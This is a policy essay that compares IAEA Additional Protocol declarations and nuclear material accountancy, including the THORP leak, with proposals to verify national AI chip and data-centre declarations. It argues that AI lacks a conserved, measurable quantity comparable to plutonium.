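# Where the IAEA Additional Protocol's Declaration Model Breaks Down for AI

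## What the Additional Protocol makes states declare

Nuclear safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, sites and activities to the IAEA, and inspectors verify the declaration. Two agreements govern most of this process. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers the nuclear material itself. A state may also conclude an Additional Protocol, which expands what it declares and where inspectors may go.

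Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow this arrangement. States would declare their AI chips and the data centers that house them, and inspectors would check the declarations. No treaty yet requires states to declare AI compute, and no international regulatory body for AI exists to receive such declarations, as Krawec notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Anyone drafting such a treaty is likely to start with the Additional Protocol, because it is already laid out like a form, with headings for places, equipment, research, exports and plans. But the Protocol supplements a safeguards agreement, and most of the measuring happens under that agreement.

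### The agreement on nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Their agreements follow a 1972 template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Its opening undertaking is to accept safeguards "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means uranium, thorium and plutonium, but not ore. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the template and the Protocol.

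Each state must run a national accounting system for this material. Accounting begins once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. From then on, the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, in grams of plutonium or of uranium and its fissile isotopes, and periodically takes a physical inventory. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. INFCIRC/153 gives this material accountancy "fundamental importance" and treats containment and surveillance (mostly seals and cameras) as a complement to it. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called the material unaccounted for, and it has error limits. Inspectors want to detect in good time the loss of a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out.

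### Iraq, North Korea and the missing half

Accountancy works well for the narrow task of checking whether the material a state declared is still where it should be. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a clandestine weapons programme while a comprehensive safeguards agreement was in force. The accounts for its declared material were sound, but they didn't reveal the programme because they covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare.

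Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness and completeness of a declaration. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state is required to declare. A state can therefore report accurately on all the material it declares and still omit an entire programme.

The second case, North Korea, differed from the first because the country's own account of its declared material suggested that something was missing. In 1992 the IAEA found inconsistencies in that account and asked to see more places, but North Korea refused. In a booklet on strengthened safeguards, the IAEA cites both countries as showing that verification must also cover undeclared material and activities.

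Lawyers have disputed whether a comprehensive agreement alone allows the IAEA to look for what a state has not declared, but the agency has operated on the basis that it does since the early 1990s. That authority is of little use, however, if inspectors don't know where to look. The IAEA's reform effort, Programme 93+2, separated proposed measures that existing agreements already permitted from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which the agency's Board of Governors approved on 15 May 1997.

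According to the IAEA, states conclude a Protocol voluntarily, but it binds them once it is in force. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 144 states with a Protocol in force by the end of 2025, and twelve more, including Iran, that had signed one but not brought it into force. According to IAEA figures for mid-2025, 138 of the 144 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six are India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board asked each nuclear-weapon state to accept only the measures it had itself identified as useful. This exception matters for AI because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI chips, and neither is bound by the Protocol on the same terms as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

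### The contents of a declaration

Article 2 sets out what a state must declare:

- **Research:** the location and a general description of fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, if the state funds, authorizes or controls it.
- **Sites:** a map of each nuclear site, with the use of every building on it and, where the use does not make them obvious, the contents.
- **Manufacture:** the scale of operations wherever anyone makes certain sensitive items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, or builds hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material).
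- **Mines:** the location, status and estimated capacity of uranium mines and of uranium and thorium concentration plants, with current national output.
- **Raw material:** stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for full accountancy, above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium, and imports and exports for non-nuclear uses above the same amounts.
- **Exempted material and waste:** nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, and certain waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
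- **Exports:** each shipment abroad of listed equipment and non-nuclear material, with its quantity and destination.
- **Plans:** the approved general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The state may also agree to give the IAEA information about how particular facilities operate. The government need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about and report private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes that the state neither funds nor controls. The same standard applies when the IAEA suspects that a place near a nuclear site is connected to the site and asks what happens there.

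Much of this is coarse by design. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) describe the list as a balance between the value of more information and the cost of supplying and using it. Under these guidelines, a state with five nuclear sites would normally begin with twelve separate declarations, one for each site and seven for the other headings. Each entry has a number so that later entries can refer to it.

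### The reporting rhythm

The two agreements run on different clocks.

| What the state sends | Agreement | When |
|---|---|---|
| First report on all nuclear material | Comprehensive | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Changes in the inventory | Comprehensive | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur |
| Material balance | Comprehensive | Within 30 days of a physical inventory |
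| Initial declaration | Additional Protocol | Within 180 days of entry into force |
| Update of the declaration | Additional Protocol | By 15 May, for the previous calendar year |
| Exports of listed equipment | Additional Protocol | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Further processing of listed waste | Additional Protocol | 180 days beforehand |

Yearly declarations can reach the IAEA much later than monthly reports. If a state puts up an ordinary storage building on a nuclear site in January, it need not declare the building until May of the following year, about sixteen months later. If a few grams of plutonium move between plants that same January, the state must report the transfer by the end of February or the first days of March.

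States must file declarations even when they have nothing to report. The US Department of Energy's one-page summary of the Protocol lists "null declarations" among the duties, for quarters without exports and for years without changes. The IAEA guidelines give the wording, "Nothing to Declare" or "No Change", and add that if an update doesn't mention an earlier entry, the agency will treat that entry as still valid. A government that hides a factory has therefore signed a false statement in a given year and cannot claim that it was never asked.

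### Complementary access

The Protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, the right to visit places beyond those where they routinely measure material. They must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. In exceptional cases the notice can be shorter still. They may visit nuclear sites, mines and storage locations selectively to check that nothing undeclared is there. They may visit other declared locations, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, to resolve an inconsistency in the declaration or a question about whether it is correct and complete. They may also confirm that a plant the state has declared decommissioned has in fact been decommissioned.

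During a visit, inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and, at some locations, examine production and shipping records. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain before requesting access. The state may also request "managed access", in which the two sides agree on how to shield commercial secrets or weapon-relevant know-how.

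Inspectors' rights are narrower at a place the state has not declared. They may specify the location, but they must first collect samples of air, soil, water or dust. They may use visual inspection and detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. Because sampling comes first, the procedure depends on a substance that leaves traces.

Even with declarations and access, the IAEA has not yet concluded that nothing is missing in nearly half of the states that have accepted both agreements. Of the 137 states with both in force during 2024, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, a finding known as the broader conclusion. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. In 2026 the European Union told the Board that 75 states had the broader conclusion and that the evaluation of another 63 was still under way.

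### Two layers

Under Article 4, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information in a Protocol declaration, so inspectors do not audit it line by line. Article 2 also states at three points that an entry does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy. The Protocol's vocabulary comes from the state's older comprehensive agreement. A "site", for instance, is the area that the state has marked out in the design information it supplies for a nuclear facility under that agreement.

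According to IAEA guidelines, staff check each declaration for internal consistency and for consistency with everything else the agency knows, including procurement records and environmental samples. The material accounts are special among these sources because the IAEA uses them to maintain a single inventory of all the safeguarded material in the state, and inspectors have checked that inventory against their own measurements.

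In a hypothetical case, a state declares that its mines produced 500 tonnes of uranium last year, that it exported 200, and that 100 remain in store. The other 200 tonnes should have reached a conversion plant, where full accountancy begins. If the plant's measured receipts come to 120 tonnes, someone has to explain the 80-tonne difference. These measurements make it possible to test the mines' declared output, which is a rough figure, without auditing the mines.

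The lower layer is informative even for the many states with a Protocol that have little or no nuclear material. If a sample from such a state contains enriched uranium, it immediately contradicts the state's near-zero balance, and the IAEA knows what to ask about.

Copying the Additional Protocol for AI would therefore copy the upper layer of declarations without the lower layer of measurement. States would list data centers, chip factories, research programmes, exports and plans, and analysts could compare the entries with one another and with satellite images or company filings. These comparisons would expose some lies, but they might miss a consistent set of false entries because there would be no measured total for the entries to contradict.

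Krawec's survey suggests that drafters will find the upper layer much easier to copy than the lower one. She looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA verification tools and discusses three at length. She rates a database of open-source information as highly feasible and voluntary reporting by AI developers as moderately feasible. The third is an itemized, confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, the counterpart of the nuclear physical inventory listing. She considers the idea sound but gives it a low rating because no authority can compel a company to file the list. A further, more technical question is whether such lists, once filed, could serve the same purpose as a measured balance.

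### The units of AI compute

An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A data center is a building or group of buildings that supplies these chips with power, cooling and network connections. Training creates or changes a model's weights, the file of numbers the model needs to run. Inference runs the model to produce output. Largely the same chips can do both, so a list of hardware does not show whether its owner is using it for training or inference.

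Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Total FLOP measures the work done, for example in training a model, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The nuclear comparison is awkward here because removing a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves it a kilogram short, but using a chip for a month on a forbidden training run doesn't change the number of chips.

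Because chips differ in speed, it helps to express capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022. For worked examples, one H100-equivalent performs 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed, achieves 40% of that on average, and draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

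10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 10 megawatts and deliver about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the whole center about 290 days, or about 29 days at a center ten times the size. These figures are approximate, and the 40% figure is the least certain. At 20%, the same hardware would deliver half as much and each run would take twice as long.

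## How a nuclear material balance tests a declaration

Material accountancy provides the measurements behind a state's declarations and works like a warehouse stocktake. The operator measures the nuclear material on hand and compares it with the amount that should be left according to the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. Some MUF is normal at many plants, so the difficult part is deciding how much is too much.

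### Closing the balance

A nuclear stocktake has to cover a defined area, called a material balance area. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines this as an area where the quantity of material in every transfer in or out can be determined and, when necessary, the quantity inside. The more accurately a plant can measure its material, the larger the area can reasonably be. A state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, which lets inspectors account for the material on either side of it.

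The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England dissolved spent reactor fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) lists separate areas for storing the fuel, cutting and dissolving it, chemical separation, and making each of the two products. The plant shut down at least every six months so that staff could measure what was in each area.

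A balance covers the time between two such physical inventories:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

"Receipts" stands for every increase, including plutonium that a reactor creates, and "shipments" for every decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay. The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. The book inventory is then 530 kg. If the operator measures 529.2 kg, the MUF is 0.8 kg. A negative MUF would mean the store appeared to have gained material.

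A MUF of 0.8 kg may mean that someone took 0.8 kg of plutonium, but it may also mean that a scale was slightly off, a clerk missed a transfer, or some powder is stuck in a pipe. To choose among these explanations, inspectors need to know how good the measurements were.

### Why the method works

An operator can dissolve plutonium, dilute it, dry it or mix it with uranium without changing the number of plutonium atoms. Only nuclear reactions and radioactive decay change that number. A reactor makes plutonium and burns some of it, and the operator calculates both amounts from the reactor's operating records. Decay is easier to calculate because it follows a fixed rate. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of 14.35 years, so 4.7% of it decays each year. If a store holds 1,000 kg of plutonium and a tenth of that is plutonium-241, the store loses about 4.7 kg in a year. That is more than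 half a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The operator has to record the loss, but an inspector can calculate it independently and would question a claim of 10 kg.

Inspectors can measure the material without trusting the operator. They weigh a container, take a sample and send it to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Analysts there can add a known amount of a rare isotope to the sample and compare the isotopes in a mass spectrometer to work out how much plutonium or uranium the sample contains. Without opening the container, inspectors can also identify the isotopes inside from their gamma rays, and estimate the amount of plutonium by counting pairs of neutrons that arrive close together or by measuring the heat the plutonium gives off.

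Nobody measures everything, so inspectors take random samples. The IAEA glossary gives the basic formula for the sample size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get the amount of concern. If 200 cans each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four (β = 0.1), inspectors need to check 88 cans.

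A cleverer thief would take 40 grams from every can. Every can in the sample would then be short by only 2%, which a quick radiation check would miss. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many containers to find empty ones and precise analysis on a few to find small shortfalls.

When inspectors have not measured a class of material, their estimate of the material unaccounted for (MUF) uses the operator's figure for that class, so the estimate is not fully independent.

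### Counting items and measuring bulk material

At most reactors and fuel stores, nuclear material sits in separate, identifiable objects such as fuel assemblies. Inspectors count the objects, check their identification numbers and confirm that nobody has opened or replaced them. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, which lets an inspector with a special viewer tell it from a dummy. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero at these sites, because inspectors are counting objects and measurement error can't explain a missing one.

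AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than like the bulk material covered in the rest of this section, but the hardest nuclear cases involve bulk material, meaning liquids, gases, powders and loose pellets. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle it. Some of it sticks to the inside of the equipment, and the operator has to estimate this "hold-up" from models. Workers may not recover the plutonium plated onto the walls of fixed pipes until they dismantle the plant. At such plants, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be nonzero.

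Reprocessing changes the accounting from counting items to measuring bulk material. At THORP, fuel assemblies arrived as items, and staff calculated their plutonium content from the reactor's records. Machines then cut up the assemblies and dissolved them in nitric acid. Staff could not measure the plutonium until the liquid reached one of two "accountancy tanks", where they weighed the whole tank and analysed a sample. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts is called the shipper-receiver difference. It works as an early check, but it relies partly on a calculation.

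### Measurement error and the alarm level

Each term in the balance has a measurement error. Part of the error is random and shrinks when staff average repeated measurements. The rest is systematic, and averaging doesn't reduce it. For example, a scale that reads 0.2% heavy will do so every time. Analysts combine the errors of all four terms into the standard deviation of the MUF, written σMUF, which describes how far the MUF would typically be from zero if nothing were missing.

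The IAEA glossary lists the standard deviation to expect when closing a material balance at different kinds of plant, as a percentage of the material. The values include 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. They date from the 1970s, but the agency still uses them as a benchmark. At 1%, a balance covering 800 kg of plutonium has a standard deviation of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

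Inspectors then have to choose an alarm level. With a low level, they catch more real losses but often accuse honest operators, and each false alarm requires an investigation. Only better measurements or smaller balances can reduce both missed losses and false alarms. The IAEA usually wants a low false alarm rate, for example 1%.

A large reprocessing plant makes the trade-off vivid. Assume it handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year. At 1%, σMUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Eight tonnes is a lot but not absurd. THORP could process up to 5 tonnes of fuel a day, and at about 7 kg of plutonium per tonne it would have needed some 230 days at full speed. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors test only for losses, the options are:

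| Alarm when MUF exceeds | False alarm rate | Chance of catching an 8 kg loss | Chance of catching an 80 kg loss | Loss caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% | 263 kg |
| 186 kg | 1% | 1.3% | 9% | 318 kg |
| 240 kg | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 372 kg |

The annual balance is close to useless for detecting a loss of one significant quantity, because it would trigger an alarm almost as often if nothing were missing. With a measurement error of 1%, about 40 significant quantities would have to be missing for an alarm to be reasonably certain. Halving the error to 0.5% would only reduce that figure to about 20.

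Critics have made this point for decades. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published "Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?" for the Nuclear Control Institute. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and credits it with a stark account of the technical and political obstacles. A yearly balance is also too slow, whatever its precision, because the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, according to the center's *Unsafeguardable*.

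### Ways to hide a loss

The statistics above assume that the operator has not falsified the books. The simplest way to divert material at a bulk plant doesn't require falsifying them. The operator removes a few kilograms, lets them show up in the MUF, and relies on measurement error to explain them. Safeguards staff call this "diversion into MUF" and look for it by adding up the MUF over several periods, because random errors tend to cancel while repeated diversions accumulate.

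An operator can also falsify the books so that the balance closes and the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Inspectors then have to find a container that holds less than the amount on its label, so they take their own measurements as well as checking the arithmetic.

More subtly, an operator can overstate the plutonium in a batch of waste to account on paper for plutonium that went elsewhere. If the measurement error is 25%, the standard deviation for waste declared to hold 20 kg is 5 kg, so an overstatement of a few kilograms is hard to detect. The IAEA glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" when an operator uses them to bring the MUF to a convenient value. Operators can also borrow material from other plants in the same state just before an inspection, so inspectors sometimes visit several plants at the same time.

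### Frequent balances, seals and cameras

Defenders of safeguards reply that no one relies on an annual balance alone. In 1990, the American Physical Society published an article by J. E. Lovett titled "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective."

One remedy is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date records of the material and its measurement errors and shares them with the IAEA almost immediately. If the 8-tonne plant closed a balance every month, each one would cover about 667 kg, and σMUF, at 1% of that amount, would fall from 80 kg to 6.7 kg. With the false alarm rate still at 1% per test, the chance of catching a sudden loss of 8 kg would rise from 1.3% to about 13%, and inspectors would catch a sudden loss of 26 kg within a month 95% of the time. However, twelve tests a year bring an 11% chance of at least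 one false alarm if the tests are independent.

Frequent balances help much less against slow diversion. Eight kilograms spread over a year is 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. Adding up the twelve results helps if the errors are independent, because the standard deviation for the year is then about 23 kg. But a systematic error repeats every month, and if all the error were systematic, the standard deviation for the year would be back at 80 kg. An error of 1% is also optimistic for a monthly balance, because the plant keeps running and staff must estimate what is inside tanks and pipes that they would normally empty for an inventory.

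Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit they don't need to measure the contents again. Some seals are wire loops with a unique marking, while others monitor a fibre-optic loop continuously and record every opening. Cameras watch doors and storage areas between visits, and radiation detectors at a gateway register nuclear material as it passes. A thief who could hide 8 kg in the measurement error of the 8-tonne plant would still have to carry it past the detectors.

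Seals and cameras cannot measure how much plutonium is in a tank. A broken seal may indicate theft or a forklift accident, and a camera can fail. The IAEA resolves such doubts by measuring the material again, but at a large bulk plant the new measurement is subject to the same errors as the first. Seals and cameras make up for some of the weakness of accountancy, but they depend on it for the initial measurement.

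### The THORP leak

THORP shows how these methods perform when material goes missing. In April 2005 a camera inspection found that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe onto the steel-lined floor of a sealed cell. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive said the leaked fuel contained 22,000 kg of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities of plutonium.

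The accounts had shown a possible sign of the leak in July and August 2004, when the shipper-receiver difference was 0.59%, slightly outside its normal range of ±0.45%, according to Modern Power Systems. The US Department of Energy reports that safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 the difference reached 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff blamed the complexity of the fuel batch and work continued. On 13 April the difference was 3.9%, and the next day it was 9%. On 18 April staff calculated that liquid had been escaping over three processing campaigns, and they shut the plant down. By then the leak had lasted at least eight months, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*.

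Other warnings had failed too. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the gauge in the cell's sump was stuck, and that its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when engineers reset it. Three samples from the sump had contained uranium or plutonium, but operators overlooked the results among a large amount of other data. Burrows and colleagues, who worked for the operator's companies, describe a "new plant" mindset in which staff thought a leak so unlikely that they assumed any sign of one had another explanation.

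The accountancy effort had helped cause the leak. The tanks hung from load cells so that staff could weigh them accurately. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and while they were only partly full, to see whether this would improve the measurements. The extra movement eventually broke the pipe.

The accounts finally exposed the leak at THORP because staff compared figures for each campaign. The yearly balance of the 8-tonne plant, with its alarm set at 186 kg, would have had only about a 37% chance of detecting a 160 kg loss. THORP doesn't test accountancy against theft, since the plutonium never left the cell, the operator recovered it all, and nobody was adjusting the books to hide it. A deliberate diversion would probably have been harder to find.

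Nuclear safeguards can miss several bombs' worth of plutonium at a large bulk plant, and a discrepancy twenty times the size they are meant to detect can go unaddressed for months. It would therefore be unfair to reject an AI declaration merely because a determined cheat could hide a small quantity. But even at THORP, someone could weigh a tank, and the weight contradicted what everyone in the control room believed. An AI declaration would need a similar check, a total that inspectors can measure without relying on the declarant.

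## Choosing what to declare

The weight of a tank at THORP could contradict the control room's account because plutonium does not vanish, so any that was missing from the tank had to be somewhere else. Ideally, an AI declaration would cover something that can be accounted for in the same way. The obvious candidates are algorithms, know-how, training data, model weights, chips, electricity and training runs, but most of them are nothing like plutonium in this respect.

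### What makes plutonium easy to account for

Five properties make plutonium suitable for a declaration:

- It is conserved, meaning that its amount changes only through events that someone can record or calculate, such as a shipment or radioactive decay.
- Nobody can copy it. A state that has 8 kg and wants 16 kg must produce or acquire another 8.
- Inspectors can measure it without trusting the declarant, for instance by sending a sample to the IAEA's own laboratory.
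- It is necessary for the outcome that the drafters want to prevent, since a nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
- It is specific to that outcome, in the sense that it has few other uses. Separated plutonium goes into some reactor fuel and some research, and into very little else.

Electricity cannot be copied, but it is not conserved. Once a machine has used a kilowatt-hour, there is nothing left to inventory.

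Inspectors can close a material balance only if the material is conserved, cannot be copied and can be measured independently. The usefulness of a closed balance depends on whether a weapon requires the material (necessity) and how few other uses the material has (specificity). If a state could build a bomb without fissile material, a perfect account of its plutonium would give no assurance that it had not built one. If plutonium were also a common building material, inspectors would learn little from finding it.

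Even nuclear materials vary in how specific they are to weapons. Most uranium ends up in power stations, and a state cannot make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel without enriching it further. Safeguards therefore treat uranium more strictly as it gets closer to weapon use. A state may not have to declare a few tonnes of impure concentrate, but inspectors care about kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

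### Testing the candidates

For AI, the outcome to prevent depends on the agreement. If the agreement forbids states from building and running AI models beyond an agreed limit, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Conserved | Impossible to copy | Measurable without trust | Necessary | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (for comparison) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or highly enriched uranium | Mostly |
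| Algorithms | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Know-how | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training data | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model weights | No | No | Only the copy on show | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes, for large models | No |
| Electricity | No | Yes | Yes, by metering | Yes | No |
| Training runs | No | Yes | Not directly | Yes, unless the state obtains the weights | Yes |

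Algorithms, know-how and training data fail for much the same reason. If an engineer takes a training method to another laboratory, the first laboratory still has it, so no count goes down. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls data, algorithms and trained models "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. These inputs aren't specific either, because the same methods and much of the same text are also used to train small, permitted models.

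Model weights are very specific items to declare, since the main use of a forbidden model's weights is to run that model. But an inventory of declared copies would not reveal an unrecorded one. Suppose a company starts the year with one copy, makes three more, deletes two and ends with two. If an employee makes another copy and takes it home, the company still has two, and its "weights unaccounted for" are still zero. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer has released it openly.

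The drafter mainly wants to know about training runs. But a run is an event that leaves the chip count unchanged, so an inspector who arrives the next morning depends on logs, which the declarant usually keeps. Electricity is easy to meter as it enters a data center, but it leaves as heat, and the data center uses it for both permitted and forbidden work.

The remaining option is to declare chips. Inspectors can count them, and copying one requires a chip factory. Chips fail and are replaced, but each failure and replacement can be recorded. Sastry and colleagues also stress that large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, and that a few companies dominate several steps in making them.

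The paper rates chips as easier to measure than the table does. Its summary says that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." This is plausible for the capacity of a hall full of chips, but it is much harder to establish what work those chips did last year. The paper is more cautious about whether dangerous models need many chips, and concedes that specialized models trained with little computation could still be dangerous, for example in military use. Its advice to leave small-scale computing out of any controls also implies that an agreement based on chips will cover only large models.

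Chips clearly fail on specificity, since largely the same ones handle training and inference, whether or not an agreement permits the model.

### Chips as centrifuges

Writers often compare chips with uranium because chips are the physical bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that they see two limits to it: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of trained weights.

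The gas centrifuge is a closer counterpart to the chip. It spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, separates slightly from the heavier uranium-238, and an enrichment plant connects many centrifuges to repeat the process. A centrifuge would get almost the same marks as a chip in the table. Inspectors can count centrifuges, and nobody can copy one the way they could copy a file, but centrifuges are not specific to weapons, because the same machines can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

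This is tolerable in nuclear safeguards because nobody relies on the centrifuges alone. States declare them as equipment, in the design information for each enrichment plant and in the Protocol's entries on manufacture and exports, while inspectors calculate the material balance for the uranium that passes through them.

Suppose that a plant receives 10,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235. It makes reactor fuel at 4.5% and leaves depleted uranium, called tails, at 0.25%. Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must add up:

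feed = product + tails

feed × 0.711% = product × 4.5% + tails × 0.25%

These equations have one solution, about 1,085 kg of product and 8,915 kg of tails. The plant took in 71.1 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors should find 48.8 kg of it in the product and 22.3 kg in the tails. If the operator had secretly removed 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity when the uranium is highly enriched, the product and tails together would contain only 46.1 kg. The calculation doesn't use the number of centrifuges or require inspectors to know what each one was doing.

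An operator could defeat this method by feeding the machines uranium that never entered the books, and the declared balance would still close. This is one reason the IAEA asks about mines and takes environmental samples inside enrichment plants, where stray particles can reveal uranium enriched to a higher level than the operator declared.

A list of a data center's chips is like a list of centrifuges from a plant where inspectors cannot see the uranium, because a data center has no equivalent of the uranium cylinders. It takes in electricity and data and produces heat and model weights. The heat doesn't show what the chips computed, and anyone with access can copy the data and the weights.

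Such a list still has some value because it shows the most the plant could have done. A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed all year could perform at most about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26. If inspectors trust the count, they can rule out that run for this year without checking any logs. They can't rule it out for a state with 100,000, which could finish the run in under two weeks at full speed and spend the rest of the year on harmless work.

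Some nuclear agreements can rely on counting equipment. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work on civilian nuclear programmes from arms control, in which states verify limits they have agreed with one another, and criticises writers on AI for often treating the two as interchangeable. Arms control inspectors under missile treaties counted missiles and launchers and did not need to account for the plutonium in the warheads. Counting was enough because a ballistic missile is a highly specific object with no everyday civilian use. An AI treaty that counted chips would use a similar method, but chips have millions of legitimate users.

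### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz's review shows how widely researchers have drawn on nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, and followed up their reference lists. She found 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

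The IAEA often comes up as a model, but most of the analyses stress its limits. They point to the agency's trouble with enforcement, software that changes quickly and is hard to monitor, the role of private companies, and the lack of a shared view of the risks. Many conclude that copying a single institution would be a mistake.

The works differ on verification. Some express doubt that AI could ever have checks as strong as the nuclear ones. Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and argued in 2023 that the difficulties might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. She also cites Hickey, who concluded from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. In the table's terms, Hickey wants engineers to design AI systems with the specificity that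 chips lack.

Hatz's main finding is that most of this literature does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, or cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to make ambitious ideas respectable today. In her view, learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

That is a fair defence of the research, since a historian can learn from a comparison that fails, but anyone copying treaty clauses needs each one to work. The review's selection rules may also have favoured the analogy. Hatz excluded works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which would have excluded some short, hostile essays, although she mentions several in passing.

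### The case against the comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that its strategic value grows by degrees. Acquiring even an old nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, but moving from a good model to a slightly better one brings no comparable change.

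Horowitz and Kahn's most developed argument is about withholding technology. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest to meeting that condition, since one company in Taiwan dominates the production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one company in the Netherlands. But Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They would rather build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that everyone already has.

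Much of this is right, but it bears more on denying chips to a state than on counting the ones it has. Inspectors could still weigh plutonium that Britain made itself. Smuggling does weaken a declaration, because a state would leave smuggled chips out of it. Horowitz and Kahn also raise the possibility that better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. This weakens a declaration too, because a count that rules out a dangerous model this year may not rule it out in three years. If the value of AI grows by degrees, the drafters will have no physical basis for deciding where to set the limit.

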